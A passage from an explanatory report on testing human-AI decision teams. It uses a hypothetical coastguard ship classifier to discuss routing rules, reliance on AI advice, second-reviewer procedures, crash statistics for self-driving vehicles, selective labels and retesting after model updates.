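The coastguard can also have a program learn the routing rule, an approach called learning to defer. The program is trained on past cases that have both a correct label and a person's answer, to predict whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on a new case. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that this requires many cases labelled by every expert, and retraining whenever the experts change. Their alternative lists the plausible labels for each image and picks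 the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. It needed up to 91.3% fewer labels from each expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that existing methods also treat a person's accuracy as fixed, although people get tired.

A learned rule for dividing cases between people and an AI can end up sending nearly all of them to people. Shi and colleagues trained one on 794 questions, with a smaller language model as the AI. It sent 95.8% of the roughly 3,100 test questions to people, which produced only 13 more correct answers than sending them all to people would have.

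With 100 images per condition, the coastguard has little data for training anything elaborate. It could start with the weather rule, add a confidence threshold for each kind of weather, and keep the thresholds only if they improve accuracy on new images.

Combining also requires an observer to label every ship. If 10% of ships appear in fog, 15% in rain, 15% at dusk and 60% in clear weather, combining would raise expected accuracy from 90.2% to 91.7%, but observers would have to label ten times as many ships as under the weather rule. Combining only in rain would raise accuracy by about 0.6 points, and observers would have to label two and a half times as many ships.

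## What happens when people decide with the AI's advice?

A routing rule fixes in advance how much the AI's label counts. If the coastguard instead shows an observer the AI's label and lets her decide, she has to judge how much to rely on it for each ship. We can't predict how well she will do this from how accurate she and the AI are when each works alone.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, describe a user who makes the right decision 60% of the time on her own and has a program that recommends the right one 70% of the time. She knows the program makes mistakes, so she accepts only half of its recommendations, but she can't tell the good ones from the bad ones. She is right in 70% of the cases where she accepts the advice and 60% of the cases where she rejects it, or 65% overall. If she had accepted every recommendation,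 she would have been right 70% of the time.

The user does worse in the paper's own version of the example. Considering the advice takes time, so after rejecting it she has less time to solve the problem and is right in only 40% of those cases. Her total falls to 55%, below what she would have scored without the program.

### When does overruling the AI pay?

When a user accepts the program's advice, her answer is the same as the program's. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from the cases where she overrules it. She scores higher than the program if she is right more often than it is in those cases.

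Suppose the program's accuracy is *a*, and the user accepts a share *h* of its right advice and a share *f* of its wrong advice. After rejecting advice, she is right with probability *u*. Her accuracy is then

*ah* + *a*(1 − *h*)*u* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*u*

The three terms cover right advice that she accepts, right advice that she rejects before finding the right answer anyway, and wrong advice that she replaces with a right answer. The total is higher than *a* when

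(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*u* > *a*(1 − *h*)(1 − *u*)

The left side is the share of cases in which the user corrects the program, and the right side is the share in which she replaces its right answer with a wrong one. If the program is 70% accurate and her accuracy stays at 60% after she rejects its advice, she has to reject wrong advice at least 1.56 times as often as right advice to do as well as the program alone. If her accuracy drops to 40% after rejecting advice, the ratio has to be at least 3.5.

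Lehner and colleagues also consider a user who accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so she rejects wrong advice 2.3 times as often as right advice. If her own accuracy stays at 60% when she rejects advice, she scores 74% overall. If it drops to 40%, she scores 66%. She spots bad advice equally well in both cases, but she beats the program only in the first.

The ship task has only two labels, so the advice matters only when the AI's label differs from the observer's. If their errors at dusk are independent, the AI alone is right on 17.6 of every 100 ships and the observer alone on 9.6. To beat the AI, when they disagree she has to be at least 1.83 times as likely to keep her label if it is right as if it is wrong.

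In fog the observer does better than the AI, so its advice helps only if it raises her score above the 74% she gets alone. The AI could correct her on 16.1 ships and mislead her on 28.1. To gain from the advice, she must switch to the AI's label at a rate at least 1.74 times as high on the ships where it could correct her as on those where it could mislead her. She therefore has to be selective about following the AI in fog, whereas at dusk she has to be selective about overruling it.

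### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the paper converts the differences in performance into standard deviations.

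People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

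Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They compare two tasks from one study, in which some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of case. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people 55% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people 81% and the two together 90%.

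The scores support this explanation. People would also have scored 69% on the hotel reviews if they had followed the AI on a random 78% of them and used their own judgement on the rest, so they could have reached that score without being able to tell good advice from bad. Following the AI on a random share of the bird pictures would have given a score between 73% and 81%. People scored 90%, so they must have known fairly well when to follow it.

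Two simple effects may explain part of the split. When the AI scores far higher than people do, anyone who sometimes ignores it at random will score below it, however good she is at the task. Using the higher of two measured scores as the benchmark also sets the benchmark slightly too high, because the higher score is partly luck. Neither effect can explain why combinations did so well when people scored higher than the AI.

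Most of these experiments predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 420 papers, and AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, so the newer systems haven't removed the problem. However, the second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the others didn't include the AI's score alone.

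### Good advice helps and bad advice hurts

An average gain can hide what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a human check is supposed to be useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked at this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that covered general knowledge, reading long documents and spotting deception. People got help only on the questions where the model was least confident. They saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.

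On the 122 such questions in the final test, people scored 28.4% without the AI's help and 38.3% with it. The AI alone scored 37.7%. The gap between the AI and the people it helped is less than one question, which is too small to show that those people did better.

Help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from the 38% of questions that the AI would have got right by itself. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and experts might catch more of the AI's errors.

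Wrong advice can make people's decisions worse. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested software meant to help nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both.

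Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Good performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others, so a fall that large presumably means the participants ended up more worried about the other patients than about the emergency patients. The notes made little difference, even when the data they marked didn't support the prediction.

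The researchers conclude that a test should include cases where the AI does well, moderately well and badly. Testing across weather conditions provides this range almost automatically. Showing observers the AI's labels in both clear weather and fog would reveal whether they cope when the advice gets worse.

### Calling a second person

Alternatively, the observer can give her own label before seeing the AI's. If the two agree, that label stands. If they disagree, a second observer, who also hasn't seen the AI's label, decides between them.

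In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with ordinary advice on ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis, faked videos and misleading headlines. They simulated the procedure using answers that people had given without AI, trying every possible pair of first and second person on each case.

The second-person procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Four datasets also included groups that received explanations along with the advice, which allowed 16 further comparisons. The procedure did better in 11 of these, about the same in two and worse in three. All three losses were on fake hotel reviews, where people alone scored 51%, so the second person did little better than chance.

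The reason lies in the disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Right final answer with advice | Right final answer with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from wrong advice but also led them to ignore much of the right advice. A second person, who had no first answer to defend, sided with the AI far more often. Having a second person decide worked better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, this approach was about 12 points less accurate than giving the first person advice.

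In these results, the procedure also adds little accuracy beyond the AI alone. The AI was right in roughly 21 of every 34 disagreements, and the second person was right in about the same number. On these averages, the procedure mainly recovers accuracy that people lose when they ignore good advice.

We can use the response rates in the table to estimate how the coastguard's observers might do. For the estimates in the next table, we assume that the AI's errors are independent of the first observer's, and that people respond to disagreement in all weather as they did in Berger and colleagues' data.

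| Condition | AI alone | Observer alone | Observer with advice | Second-person procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 90% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Dusk | 88% | 80% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Rain | 84% | 83% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Fog | 62% | 74% | 73.9% | 70.5% |

Only in rain is the observer with advice more accurate than both the AI and the observer alone, who are almost equally accurate there. At dusk the advice helps her but leaves her four points behind the AI. She sticks to her right labels only 1.2 times as often as to her wrong ones (80% against 66%), and she would need a ratio of 1.83 to match the AI. In fog the advice makes no difference on average, because it corrects her on as many ships as it misleads her on.

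The second-person procedure does worst of the human options in fog because the AI is wrong so often. But as with routing, this result depends on whether people and the AI fail on the same cases. The estimate assumes that the second observer makes many of the same mistakes as the AI, as people did in the ten datasets. If her errors were independent of both the AI's and the first observer's, the procedure would score 78.6% in fog and beat every other option.

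The procedure also takes more staff. In the ten datasets, it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. On the same assumptions, the coastguard would need one for 14% of ships in clear weather and 44% in fog. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second role to the most accurate people, who would then see only the contested cases. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, pairing someone with a high performer beat giving that person advice by 6 to 17 points, but pairing them with a low performer was slightly worse than advice.

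### Does it help to tell people where the AI is weak?

The response rates in the table above are averages over people who mostly didn't know when to expect errors. An observer who knows that the AI does badly in fog could follow its advice less there and more at dusk. Researchers have tried to give people this kind of knowledge in several experiments.

The simplest way to tell people how much to rely on an adviser is to label it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a few seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The label described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained to identify aircraft "under these conditions" or as still being tested and trained. The study compared the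 cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratio between the tested and untested rates is more reliable than the percentages, because the paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as these.

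The result shows only that some people act on a statement about test conditions and others ignore it. A coastguard that put "weak in fog" on the screen couldn't assume that its observers would act on it. Nor does the result show that the label made the cadets more accurate. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so a "tested" adviser was no better than an untested one.

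The cadets also followed the AI's wrong advice less often. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they rejected right advice about as often as the public did (44.4% against 45.1%). The researchers suggest military training as a possible cause. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

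#### Showing the surroundings

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had 90 online participants decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. Nobody told participants about this weakness, so they had to notice for themselves when the AI failed. Everyone saw six charts of the planned landing. Some also saw information about the conditions (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry), and some of those had to answer questions about it. Participants made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

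The extra information significantly reduced agreement with the AI when it was wrong (p = 0.0006), but even the people who engaged with the information most still accepted about 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations. Neither overall agreement (p = 0.08) nor people's stated trust in the AI's abilities (p = 0.48) changed significantly. Asking people whether they trust an AI may therefore reveal little about whether they catch its errors.

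People may have become better at judging landings rather than worked out which weather the AI couldn't handle. In a parallel experiment with an AI that was always right, the same information made people's first decisions more accurate, before they had seen any advice. An observer on watch can see the fog but doesn't know how the AI performs in it, and this experiment didn't test the effect of telling people that.

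#### Showing who is more likely to be right

An observer who knows the AI is unsure still needs to know whether she is likely to do better. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated the AI's and the human's chances of being right in each case. The task was to predict from a person's job and background whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

To estimate a participant's chance of being right, the researchers fitted simple rules to some of her predictions and let her correct them. They then checked how often the rules gave the right answer in similar past cases. They tested three ways of using this estimate and the one for the AI with 293 participants. One showed both estimates. The other two changed how the advice appeared, to encourage participants to follow the AI when it was more likely to be right and to think for themselves when they were.

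All three led people to rely on the AI more appropriately than showing only its confidence did, especially when the AI was wrong, and they improved the final decisions. Most ratings of how people felt about the process didn't differ significantly.

The coastguard could do a rough version of this with figures it already has, by displaying "AI 62%, observers 74%" in fog. But these are averages for a condition, while Ma and colleagues' estimates were for individual cases. Their task also used a short list of facts about each person, which makes finding similar past cases much easier than with photographs of ships.

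#### Teaching by example

In the experiment closest to the coastguard's problem, people had to say whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how people used the AI without guidance. A program then searched for groups of similar images where people should have relied on the AI more, or less, than they did, and a language model described each group, such as clear highways at night.

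Participants learned about these groups through short lessons. In each one, they labelled an example with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the whole group, along with people's and the AI's accuracy on it and advice on whom to rely on. About 50 people took part in each version of the experiment, and each labelled 20 test images.

| Version | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
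|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons first | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons, plus recommendations during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations during the task only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over using the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The trained group also beat the AI alone by 3.6 points, so this looks like complementarity. Lessons built from image groups found by an older method didn't produce a significant gain, which suggests that practice and feedback weren't enough on their own.

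On multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, the lessons had no effect. People scored 20 points lower than the AI, and its explanations often included signs of uncertainty, so people may have had little left to learn about when to doubt it. Recommendations to use or ignore the AI during the task didn't significantly help in either experiment. They may even have hurt performance on exam questions, though the 5-point drop wasn't significant after correction.

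The experiment also offers evidence about giving observers a table of per-condition accuracy. Before starting, every participant, including those who got no lessons, read a card listing the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on particular kinds of image. For traffic lights, the card listed 90% accuracy on images with more than five lights and 62% on those with one to four. People who had only the card scored 77.2%, slightly below both the AI and people working alone. The experiment had no group without the card, so it can't show whether the card helped, but the card clearly wasn't enough to produce complementarity.

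People may also fail to learn the pattern they are taught. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's weak areas in their own words. Only half described them correctly, and that half were more accurate afterwards. A coastguard that trains its observers should check what they have learned, for example by asking them to predict whether the AI will be right on a few new images.

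### Adding a third arm

The coastguard can't calculate from these findings how well its own observers will do with the AI's advice in fog. It has to measure that by adding a third arm to the ship test, so that it tests the AI alone, people alone, and people with the AI's advice in every condition.

Each observer can label half the images in each condition with the AI's label shown and half without it, with the halves swapped for half the observers. Every image then gets ten assisted and ten unassisted labels, and no observer sees the same ship twice. Because the assisted and unassisted scores come from the same images and the same observers, the effect of advice is easier to detect than the gap between people and the AI.

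The assisted score in each condition should be compared with the better of the observers' unassisted score and the AI's own score. If observers scored 80% alone and 84% with advice at dusk, while the AI scored 88%, leaving out the AI's score would make the advice look like a success. The coastguard can test whether advice helps more in some conditions than in others with the same interaction tests it used for the AI's lead.

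It should also count how often observers end up with the right label, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. A single rate of agreement with the AI can't distinguish good reliance from bad. An observer who agrees with the AI on 62% of ships in fog might be following it only when it is right, or might be choosing at random. Misses and false alarms also need separate counts, because the AI raises many false alarms in fog. With its advice, an observer in fog could find more smugglers but also send out more wasted patrols, leaving her accuracy unchanged.

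Observers' responses to the AI's rare errors are the hardest part to measure. The AI mislabels five of the 100 ships in clear weather, so any estimate of how observers handle its mistakes there would be based on only five ships. Adding more images that the AI gets wrong would enlarge the sample, but the AI would then seem to fail far more often than it really does, and observers might trust it less. Using more clear-weather images in total and splitting them among the observers is safer, because each person still sees a realistic share of errors.

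The order of the images can also change the result. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people followed more wrong advice from automation that was constantly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. On a real coast, an observer might see the AI get nearly everything right for a week before the fog comes in. A test that shuffles fog and clear images together would not reveal any habit of relying on the AI that she formed during that week. At least some observers in the assisted arm should therefore work through a long run of clear images before they see any with fog.

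The third arm could lead to different rules for different conditions. Under the estimates above, the AI would label ships on its own in clear weather and at dusk, observers would use its advice in rain, and they would work without it in fog. If the advice doesn't help in fog, turning it off there does no harm and spares the observer from judging 44 disagreements in every 100 ships. The coastguard could turn it back on if lessons made it useful in fog, but it would first have to test observers who had taken the lessons.

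## Do test results hold in real use?

If the coastguard finishes its test in spring and applies the new rules the following winter, the ships, the fog, the observers and the classifier may all have changed by then. A 95% confidence interval from the test allows for only some of these changes.

| What changes after the test | Does the interval allow for it? |
|---|---|
| Different ships of the same kinds, in the same sort of fog | Yes |
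| Different observers from the same staff | Yes, if the calculation includes differences between people |
| Thicker fog, new kinds of ship or another stretch of coast | No |
| Smoke, or any other condition missing from the test | No |
| Rarer ships of interest | No |
| Tired or hurried observers | No, unless the test included them |
| A new version of the classifier | No |

The interval accounts for chance in which cases the testers drew from the population they sampled, but not for a change in that population. Suppose 80 of the 100 fog images showed thin fog, in which the observers scored 80% and the AI 65%. In the other 20, which showed thick fog, both scored 50%. The overall scores are then 74% and 62%, a lead of 12 points for the observers, with an interval of 2 to 22. If 90% of the ships in fog next winter are in thick fog, the lead will shrink to 1.5 points, which is outside the interval.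 Testing more images with the same mix of fog would only narrow the interval around 12. Smugglers could cause such a change on purpose by sailing when the fog is thickest.

Rare targets add to the uncertainty. The fog test included only ten ships of interest, and the AI found nine, so its 90% sensitivity has a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. An observer who saw a ship of interest in one in ten test images may also look less carefully on watches where only one ship in 500 is of interest.

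Human performance can vary greatly with the hour, as driving data show. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated crash rates for human drivers in four US counties and found that rates between midnight and 4 am were about two to six times the overall average. In *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), Waymo, the robotaxi company that ran the study, attributes the increase to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Those hours account for only 1.5% of the miles people drive, so even a crash rate four times the average would produce just 6% of all crashes. An average over all hours would hardly reveal the problem, and neither would an afternoon test of rested observers.

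### Can field records replace a test?

The coastguard could skip the test and count mistakes on the job, where the fog and fatigue are real. Researchers have tried something similar with automated vehicle crashes.

Driving involves much more than classification. A car that recognises a stop sign also has to brake, which changes what its cameras see next and what the driver behind does. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that recorded images can be used to compare perception, but claims about driving also need evidence on how commands, motion and later observations interact. A car can misread a sign without crashing, or read everything correctly and get hit from behind. Crash rates therefore don't measure accuracy in each condition, but crash records have a weakness that the coastguard's logs could share.

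*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) draws on 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation and 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. About half of the 2,100 involved self-driving vehicles, and the rest involved driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise. It reports that accidents of self-driving vehicles were 5.25 times as frequent as human ones at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning, but that in rain the odds were 0.335 times as high.

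These ratios come from a matched case-control study of 548 crashes of self-driving vehicles in California. In medicine, such a study compares people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who don't (the controls), to see whether more of the cases were exposed to something, such as smoke. Abdel-Aty and Ding used the self-driving crashes as cases and crashes of human-driven vehicles as controls. They matched each case to five controls at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then used a statistical model to compare each case with its own five controls and estimate how features such as rain or turning changed the odds that a crash involved a self-driving vehicle.

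In a medical study, the controls show how common the exposure is among people without the disease. Here the controls are crashes too, so the data contain no ordinary driving. A high odds ratio for dusk means that dusk accounts for a larger share of self-driving vehicles' crashes than of comparable human crashes. This can be true even if a self-driving vehicle is no more likely than a human driver to crash at dusk.

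### Why crash counts need mileage

This invented example shows how far apart the two can be.

| | Self-driving | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in daylight | 40 million | 190 million |
| Crashes in daylight | 80 | 950 |
| Miles at dusk | 10 million | 10 million |
| Crashes at dusk | 20 | 50 |
| Crashes per million miles, in daylight and at dusk | 2 | 5 |

The self-driving vehicles crash 60% less often per mile in both kinds of light. Yet the odds ratio for dusk is (20/80) / (50/950), or 4.75, because they do a fifth of their driving at dusk and people do a twentieth. In general,

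odds ratio = (R at dusk / R in daylight) × (M for self-driving / M for human)

where R is the self-driving crash rate divided by the human one, and M is a group's dusk miles divided by its daylight miles. Crash records alone give only the left side.

Matching by place and time removes some of the difference in mileage. But the same hour can be dusk in winter and daylight in summer, and the two groups may have driven different amounts in each season. The researchers didn't match on weather, so a fleet that parked during heavy rain could get a low odds ratio for rain even if it drove badly in rain. Even with identical mileage, an odds ratio of 5 for dusk could mean the vehicle is as safe as human drivers at dusk and five times safer in daylight.

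The dusk result also rests on few crashes. The paper's supplement gives the share of crashes in each condition, from which an unadjusted odds ratio is easy to calculate:

| Condition | Share of 548 self-driving crashes | Share of all human crashes | Unadjusted odds ratio | Reported odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 (1.42–2.78) |
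| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.335 (0.195–0.577) |

Only about 14 of the 548 crashes happened at dawn or dusk, and the comparison gives the opposite result before matching and adjustment. Adjustment can legitimately reverse a result, but this model also adjusts for how badly people were hurt. Injury severity is a consequence of the crash, so adjusting for it could distort the other estimates. A tenfold change based on about 14 crashes needs confirmation from other data.

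Abdel-Aty and Ding say that they wanted to compare the characteristics of crashes, not to compare crashes with safe driving. They call a direct comparison "not viable" because the two groups differ so much in number of vehicles and in how much they drive. The abstract's statement that accidents "occur more frequently" at dusk is easy to misread as a claim about risk.

Crash rates per mile are comparable only if both sides count the same kind of crash. According to the supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding, self-driving vehicles in California had 67 accidents in 2.6 million miles in 2019, or about 25 per million miles. Human drivers had 187,211 in 351 billion miles, or about 0.5 per million (the supplement prints 0.05, which doesn't match its own counts). The self-driving rate is nearly 50 times as high, but the human figure comes from a report on crashes that killed or injured someone, while California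 requires companies testing self-driving vehicles to report property damage of any amount (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the size of the crash dataset but objected that the statistics don't describe in detail the systems involved or what went wrong.

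*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on self-driving vehicles with the mix in police reports on human drivers. The share of crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for self-driving vehicles as for human drivers. This seems to contradict the earlier result on turning, but Jang does not consider the two studies directly comparable. The share of crashes that involve turning also doesn't measure how likely a vehicle is to crash when it turns.

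Jang also found that the companies' own crash descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other vehicle. A language model classifying crashes from these descriptions identified only 7 of the 26.

### Newer comparisons by place and hour

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. To make the crash counts comparable, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met or might have met that standard. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data.

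Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

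The same study leaves open how conditions affect the comparison with human drivers. It found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't show relative risk, because they had no data on miles driven in each lighting condition. Waymo says the share of its driving done overnight is about four times that of human drivers, which could explain its higher share of crashes in the dark even if its cars drive no worse then.

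Waymo's researchers have since adjusted for place and hour. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide driving into slices, such as small areas of a city, and calculate

human benchmark = sum of (Waymo's miles in a slice × human crash rate in that slice) / Waymo's total miles

This is the same weighted average that the coastguard uses for its condition mix. It estimates how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo drives. In San Francisco, it raised the human benchmark by between 10% and 47%, depending on crash severity.

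Scanlon and colleagues compared 127 million Waymo miles with human driving at the same places, hours, and days of the week. They estimated that people driving at those places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than this benchmark (77% to 88%), and it was significantly lower in every time window. Waymo employees did this study, but the independent IIHS study found a result in the same direction.

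These comparisons are much better evidence about risk than a mix of crashes, but they don't give separate results for rain, fog or dusk. Chen and colleagues explain that crash records usually note such conditions, while records of human mileage are much less detailed. The 2024 result for dusk therefore remains unconfirmed. The coastguard should log the conditions for every ship, including those that both the AI and the human labelled correctly.

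### When nobody learns the right answer

If the coastguard boards only the ships it flags, it never learns what the others were carrying. This additional problem mostly doesn't arise with crashes.

In the fog test, the AI flagged 46 of the 100 ships, and nine of those were of interest. At sea, boarding those 46 would reveal the nine and the 37 false alarms. The other 54 would sail on, and nobody would learn how many of them were of interest. The AI's accuracy could then be anywhere from 9%, if all 54 were, to 63%, if none were. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

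Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) dealt with missing outcomes in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail, and an algorithm recommends one or the other based on age and criminal history. If the judge requires bail, nobody can see whether the person would have committed a crime or missed court if released without payment.

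The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in a random selection of cases. This makes it possible to calculate the *difference* in errors between the judge alone and the judge with advice, even though the total for each is unknown. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 550 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 130 |
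| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 300 | 320 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released. With advice, the judge released ten fewer of them, so ten more must be among those who got bail. By the same reasoning, ten more people got bail unnecessarily. Advice therefore prevented ten errors of one kind and caused ten of the other, so the total number of errors didn't change.

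In the real data, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't improve accuracy.

The experiment had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Where the algorithm would have released someone and the judge required bail, the outcome of release is unknown, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how the algorithm compares with the judge. Those limits still indicated that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, in particular by requiring unnecessary bail more often. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These are interim results from one county, so they don't show that judges elsewhere would also beat an algorithm.

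The coastguard could randomise its AI's advice in the same way, but it would also have to board a random sample of the ships that nobody flagged. Courts find out when a released person misses a hearing or gets arrested again, whereas the coastguard may never learn about a smuggler it doesn't stop. If it boards one in ten unflagged ships, each smuggler it finds on them counts as about ten in the estimate.

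### Keeping the rule up to date

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Frequent changes to the system make it even harder to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook advises government test teams to join a project early, keep evaluating as developers refine the model, and continue after the system enters service. It also recommends testing how people and the system work together, including whether people's trust matches the system's performance.

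A sensible first step for the coastguard is a winter-long field trial on its own coast, in which the AI labels every ship but nobody sees the labels. This tests the AI in real fog and traffic without letting its mistakes affect anyone. The observers can keep deciding as usual, so the trial also measures their performance on real watches. If the coastguard plans to show them the AI's advice, it will need a second trial in which they see it.

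#### Conditions nobody tested

Even a full winter of testing will miss some conditions, so the rule needs a default for them. In April 2026, for example, an empty Waymo vehicle entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). The company's low crash rate over tens of millions of miles did not indicate this risk.

Waymo suspended service in San Antonio. It also placed extra limits on where or how its vehicles could operate while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026).

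If smoke from a wildfire drifts over the water, the coastguard can't stop ships from passing while it runs a new test. Its default could be to have observers decide, using radar and a radio call to the ship. The test provides no evidence that people are good at recognising ships in smoke, but unlike an AI that only labels photographs, they can ask for more information or send a patrol boat closer. The default should also apply to extreme versions of tested conditions, such as fog thicker than any in the test.

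#### New versions of the AI

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 over the risk of their driving into floods. Less than two weeks after the company sent a software patch to the whole fleet, another empty vehicle got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods*. An update meant to improve how a system handles a condition needs to be tested in that condition before anyone relies on it.

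The new version also needs a test in all the other conditions, with the old and new versions labelling the same images. Suppose the new version gets 70 of 100 fog images right instead of 62, with 14 newly right and 6 newly wrong. The 95% interval for the improvement is about minus 1 to 17 percentage points, so 100 images are too few to confirm even an 8-point gain. Observers who use the AI's advice need retesting too, since they may have learned to distrust the old version on ships that the new one recognises.

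#### Monitoring each condition

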